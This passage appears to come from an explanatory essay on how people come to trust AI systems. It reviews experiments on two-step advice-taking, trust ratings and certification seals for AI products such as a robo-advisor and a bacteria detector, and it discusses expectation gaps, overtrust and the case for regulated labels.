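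It is hard to know how general this finding is, because the evidence of overreliance comes from only four students' cases and other experiments found the opposite. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. Veterinary radiologists are closer to dermatologists than online volunteers are, so this result gives some reason to doubt that deciding first made Küper's doctors easier to mislead.

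The Bremen experiment also confirms that trust ratings predict behavior poorly. Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI. The dermatologists' results imply a similar correlation, 0.24, between trust and the weight of advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.43, possibly because its questions asked more directly about relying on the system. Even a correlation of 0.43 leaves more than 80% of the differences in behavior unexplained.

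Only the two-step test shows whether the AI's advice changed anyone's mind. Spillner and colleagues therefore recommend it for studying how people's judgment complements an AI's, but think that showing the advice immediately may suit everyday use better. They also advise developers to test a system in its intended workflow. If doctors at a hospital will see the AI's advice as soon as they open an image, the test would not record a first decision, so developers could not calculate either of Schemmer's measures.

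## Using certificates to tell people which AI systems to trust

Someone who lets an app invest their savings usually has nothing to compare its choices with, whereas a dermatologist can at least compare an AI's assessment with the image. Even if the app provides an explanation, the investor still has to work out what it implies about the app's reliability. Technical documentation isn't much help either, because it suits regulators and experts better than lay people, as Scharowski and colleagues noted in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023).

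With a certificate, an expert checks the system and users only have to notice the seal. This is attractive if you want lay people to be able to judge how reliable a system is, as Krämer does. But users can notice a seal without knowing what the certifier checked.

### What to certify, who should do it, and what to tell users

Certifiers can examine how a company works, what data it used to train a system, or how the system behaves. Alina Tausch, Wischnewski and two colleagues compared two kinds of assurance in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They invented FinBot, a robo-advisor (a program that invests people's money). Some participants read that TÜV, a German agency best known for inspecting cars, had certified that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes. Others read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot worked correctly.

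A proof is stronger than ordinary testing because it covers every possible customer, including those unlike anyone in the tests. For a robo-advisor, the property to prove might be that it recommends a low-risk portfolio to every customer who wants to avoid risk. Researchers turn the neural network and this property into one logical formula. A solver then either confirms that the formula always holds or finds a customer for whom it fails. The guarantee covers only that property, so a robo-advisor could pass and still lose its customers' money, because low-risk investments can do badly too.

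People care a lot about who certifies AI systems. Abdelwahab Gaballah, Cetinkaya, Wischnewski and Sasse interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users in 2026. According to *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, both groups preferred independent certifiers, and lay users viewed certification more positively than experts did. In another set of interviews, for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted users to certify AI, "quite democratically". That would be hard to reconcile with the reason for having certificates, which is that most users can't check a system themselves. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* also describes interviewees who doubted that metrics alone could create trust, and many who saw labels as an interim solution to be used alongside fuller reports.

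Lay users preferred to have the check repeated annually, while the experts wanted monitoring tied to updates. The experts are probably right, since a company can update its system a week after the annual check and keep the seal on a version that nobody has examined. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Impermanence* that existing certifications are inadequate for systems that keep changing.

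Certifiers also have to make clear what they did not check. In 1999, Houston and Taylor studied WebTrust, a seal for online shops that covered business practices and security. Shoppers who saw it expected better products, although the seal didn't cover product quality. Houston and Taylor called this the expectation gap. Lins and Sunyaev (2023) note in *Advancing the presentation of IS certifications* that earlier researchers partly attributed the inconsistent results on certificates to this kind of misunderstanding.

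### Seals that did not raise trust

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment on whether seals increase trust in AI systems, with a qualitative part on what people expect from such seals. In general, the seals did not affect trust, but participants who trusted the institution behind the seal trusted the AI system more.

People who trust certifiers may also trust most organizations and most technology, so their trust in a certified system doesn't establish that a seal works if a respected institution issues it. A better test would show participants the same system with a seal from one of several institutions, chosen at random.

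Participants wanted verification the most, even though they understood verification seals the least. They also considered it more important than seals for transparency or training data, and relevant to how well the AI performs. Lay people may take "verified" to mean that someone has checked that the system gets things right. If so, they want more than a proof can offer, and a verification seal could easily create an expectation gap of its own.

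The researchers explained the lack of an effect with the trust tipping point, an idea from Adam and colleagues. A label can raise trust in a system that seems doubtful, but it adds nothing once a system seems trustworthy enough. This is a little worrying for certifiers, because it means that labels raise trust most in the systems that seem least trustworthy.

Tausch and colleagues also found no effect on trust in their FinBot experiment, which they ran around the turn of 2025 with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much of it to let FinBot invest. On average they gave it about €51,700 when they read nothing about quality checks, €54,500 when TÜV had certified it, and €56,000 when it came with a proof, but these differences were not significant. The median was higher with a proof (€65,000, against €50,000 for both other versions),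 which the researchers take as a hint that verification may affect behavior even if it doesn't affect trust. But a test that compares ranks instead of averages also showed no significant difference (p = 0.42). Participants gave a certified human adviser about €59,700, significantly more than they gave the three versions of FinBot on average.

The proof did make people think they understood FinBot better. Their ratings of statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works" rose from 2.95 to 3.30 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may be justified, because they had read about what the proof did and didn't cover. But they could learn little about how FinBot picks investments from knowing that a proof exists, so some of them probably just felt better informed.

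At the end, participants learned that FinBot had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. This made a large difference to their trust, although the result depended partly on the market and a loss doesn't show that FinBot ignored anyone's preferences.

### When a certified system makes mistakes

Anyone who issues certificates has to expect some certified systems to disappoint users. Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer studied this in 2026. Seals of trust are now among Wischnewski's main topics, according to RC Trust's *Magdalena Wischnewski* page. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the main results. In an online experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable.

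Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 versus 3.19) and were less vigilant, meaning less inclined to monitor it (3.67 versus 3.87). After they used it, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either.

The certificate still affected trust indirectly, through what psychologists call expectation violation, the gap between what people expect and what they experience. People expected more of a certified system, so they were more disappointed when it performed badly, which lowered their trust. The certificate also had a benefit with the unreliable system, where it raised relative AI reliance.

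People trusted a system less because of its certificate but followed its good advice more, which is possible because the two measures cover different things. Trust after use reflects the whole experience, including every error people noticed, while relative AI reliance covers only the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Suppose that a participant sees 20 images, and on five of them she is first wrong and the AI is right. Without a certificate, she accepts its answer on two of those five. With a certificate, she is more willing to believe the AI and accepts its answer on three. But she also notices that it is wrong on eight other images, which she didn't expect from a certified system, so she ends up annoyed and trusts it less than she would have without the certificate.

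The certificate may also have counteracted algorithm aversion by giving people a reason to keep considering each answer after seeing a few mistakes.

OwnYourAI describes the higher relative AI reliance as more appropriate reliance, but that also depends on whether the certificate lowered relative self-reliance by making people worse at rejecting wrong advice. This matters a great deal when the system is unreliable. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no task and make their errors independently. The person is wrong and the AI right in 24% of cases, and the reverse is true in another 24%. If a certificate makes people accept both good and bad advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy doesn't change. If the AI is instead right 90% of the time, the shares are 36% and 6%, and the same change adds three right answers per 100 cases.

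OwnYourAI also reports that trust in an unreliable system declined more sharply when the system was certified. But people who saw a certificate started with trust about a third of a point higher, so their trust would have fallen further even if everyone had ended at the same level. That would be good for calibration, since people should lower their trust in an unreliable system. It could hurt the certifier, though, because people may take its next seal less seriously.

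This is a stronger test than the 2024 experiment, which measured whether seals raise trust but not whether the system deserved it. By varying reliability, Wischnewski and her co-authors could see whether a certificate leads people to trust good systems more than bad ones. It can't have done so before use, because the certificate was the same however reliable the system was, and nobody had seen the system perform. Afterwards, people corrected their trust from experience, but they could only do this because they saw a series of results within a short time. Someone whose loan application an AI has rejected sees one decision and may never find out whether it was wrong. People depend on certificates most in cases like this, where experience will do the least to correct misplaced trust in them.

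### Why labels raised trust in other experiments

Researchers outside Krämer's group have been more positive about labels. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments in which people read about AI systems with or without a simple "Trustworthy AI" label. The label raised people's trust in the systems and their intention to use them. Labels that listed the principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect.

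In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a label with several levels, modeled on the traffic-light scores on some European foods. The 100 participants judged fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. When a product had a better label, they trusted it more, wanted to use it more, and thought it was worth more money. The label didn't change their opinion of the brand.

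The breakfast study described in OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?* had a less encouraging result. In that experiment, 436 people got recommendations from an AI breakfast guide, along with an explanation, a seal, both or neither. Explanations improved their factual understanding, but neither explanations nor the seal raised trust. Here are the average trust ratings from the three experiments for which figures are available:

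| System | Label | Trust without label | Trust with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot | TÜV certificate | 3.16 | 3.06 |
| FinBot | Mathematical proof | 3.16 | 3.04 |
| Breakfast guide | Newly invented seal | 3.89 | 3.86 |
| Bacteria detector, before use | Certificate | 3.19 | 3.53 |

An effect as large as the one for the bacteria detector would have shown up about nine times out of ten in groups the size of those in the FinBot experiment, so small samples don't explain why the FinBot and breakfast experiments found no effect.

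The tipping point might explain the result for the breakfast guide, which people already trusted fairly well without a seal. It doesn't explain the result for FinBot, which people initially trusted about as little as the bacteria detector. The low stakes of choosing breakfast are another possible reason, but de Almeida and colleagues found their labels worked in both high- and low-stakes situations.

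The wording is probably the most likely explanation for the FinBot result. Participants in the TÜV group also read that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. Few real companies would print that under a seal. If this disclaimer canceled the effect, people understood the certificate quite well, and the result is more encouraging for certification than it looks. Testing this would require running the experiment with and without the disclaimer.

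Pfeuffer's participants, by contrast, each judged products with better and worse labels and knew nothing else about how trustworthy the products were, so it would have been strange for them to ignore the labels. The experiment shows that people understand such a label and can use it to compare products, but not how much the label would matter to someone who is also looking at price and reviews.

The measures differ too. De Almeida and colleagues asked about trust and intentions, as did Pfeuffer, and neither experiment could show whether people would later take good advice and reject bad advice. Their results fit the bacteria experiment, in which the certificate also raised trust before use, but provide little evidence of what happens once people know the system.

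### Overtrust and the case for regulation

A certificate can make people trust a system too much. In the bacteria experiment, people trusted a certified system more and watched it less before they knew anything about how it performed. Whether they were right to do so depends on how hard it is for a bad system to get certified.

Suppose that half of all systems are reliable, and that a certifier passes 90% of the reliable ones and 20% of the unreliable ones. A certified system is then reliable 82% of the time and an uncertified one 11% of the time, so people would be right to pay attention to the seal. If the certifier instead passes 80% of the unreliable systems, the figures are 53% and 33%, and the seal is much less informative. The two seals could look the same, and experiments with invented certificates can't show which of these cases people face in practice.

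The wording of a label can also create trust unrelated to reliability. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word didn't significantly change how they judged specific situations, but those who read "trustworthy" were more inclined to see the AI as benevolent. "Reliable" is probably the safer word for a seal, since certifiers can measure reliability.

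Krämer doubts that anything except money will persuade companies to solve this on their own. In the interview with Steffen, she asked who would want to spend money on making systems more trustworthy, or on communicating "more honestly" how trustworthy they are, and concluded that "we probably need regulation". She also criticized large companies for in effect running massive field studies by putting systems such as ChatGPT on the market without testing whether they are trustworthy.

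Labels might supply some of the missing incentive. If people pay more for a product with a good label, as Pfeuffer's results suggest, the maker of a trustworthy product has a reason to get one. But Pfeuffer also found that people rated unlabeled products about the same as products with an intermediate label, so a company that expects a low score does better without a label.

In theory, buyers could treat a missing label as a bad sign. De Almeida and colleagues found some evidence that they do, since people trusted an unlabeled system less after seeing a labeled one. The two findings may be compatible. In Pfeuffer's earlier study, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), people rated the unlabeled products before they saw any labels, so they had no reason to find a missing one suspicious. If the later study used the same order, buyers may start to penalize unlabeled products only once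 labels are common.

Even then, a voluntary scheme would be unfair to some companies with good systems. A small company that can't afford certification would lose trust that its product deserves, and buyers couldn't tell it from a company that is hiding something. Mandatory labels with several levels would avoid this, because a missing label would no longer be ambiguous and companies would have to show even poor scores. Such labels would fit Krämer's call for regulation, though she did not propose them in the interview. They would need a certifier that can keep up with updates, and someone to pay for all the checks.
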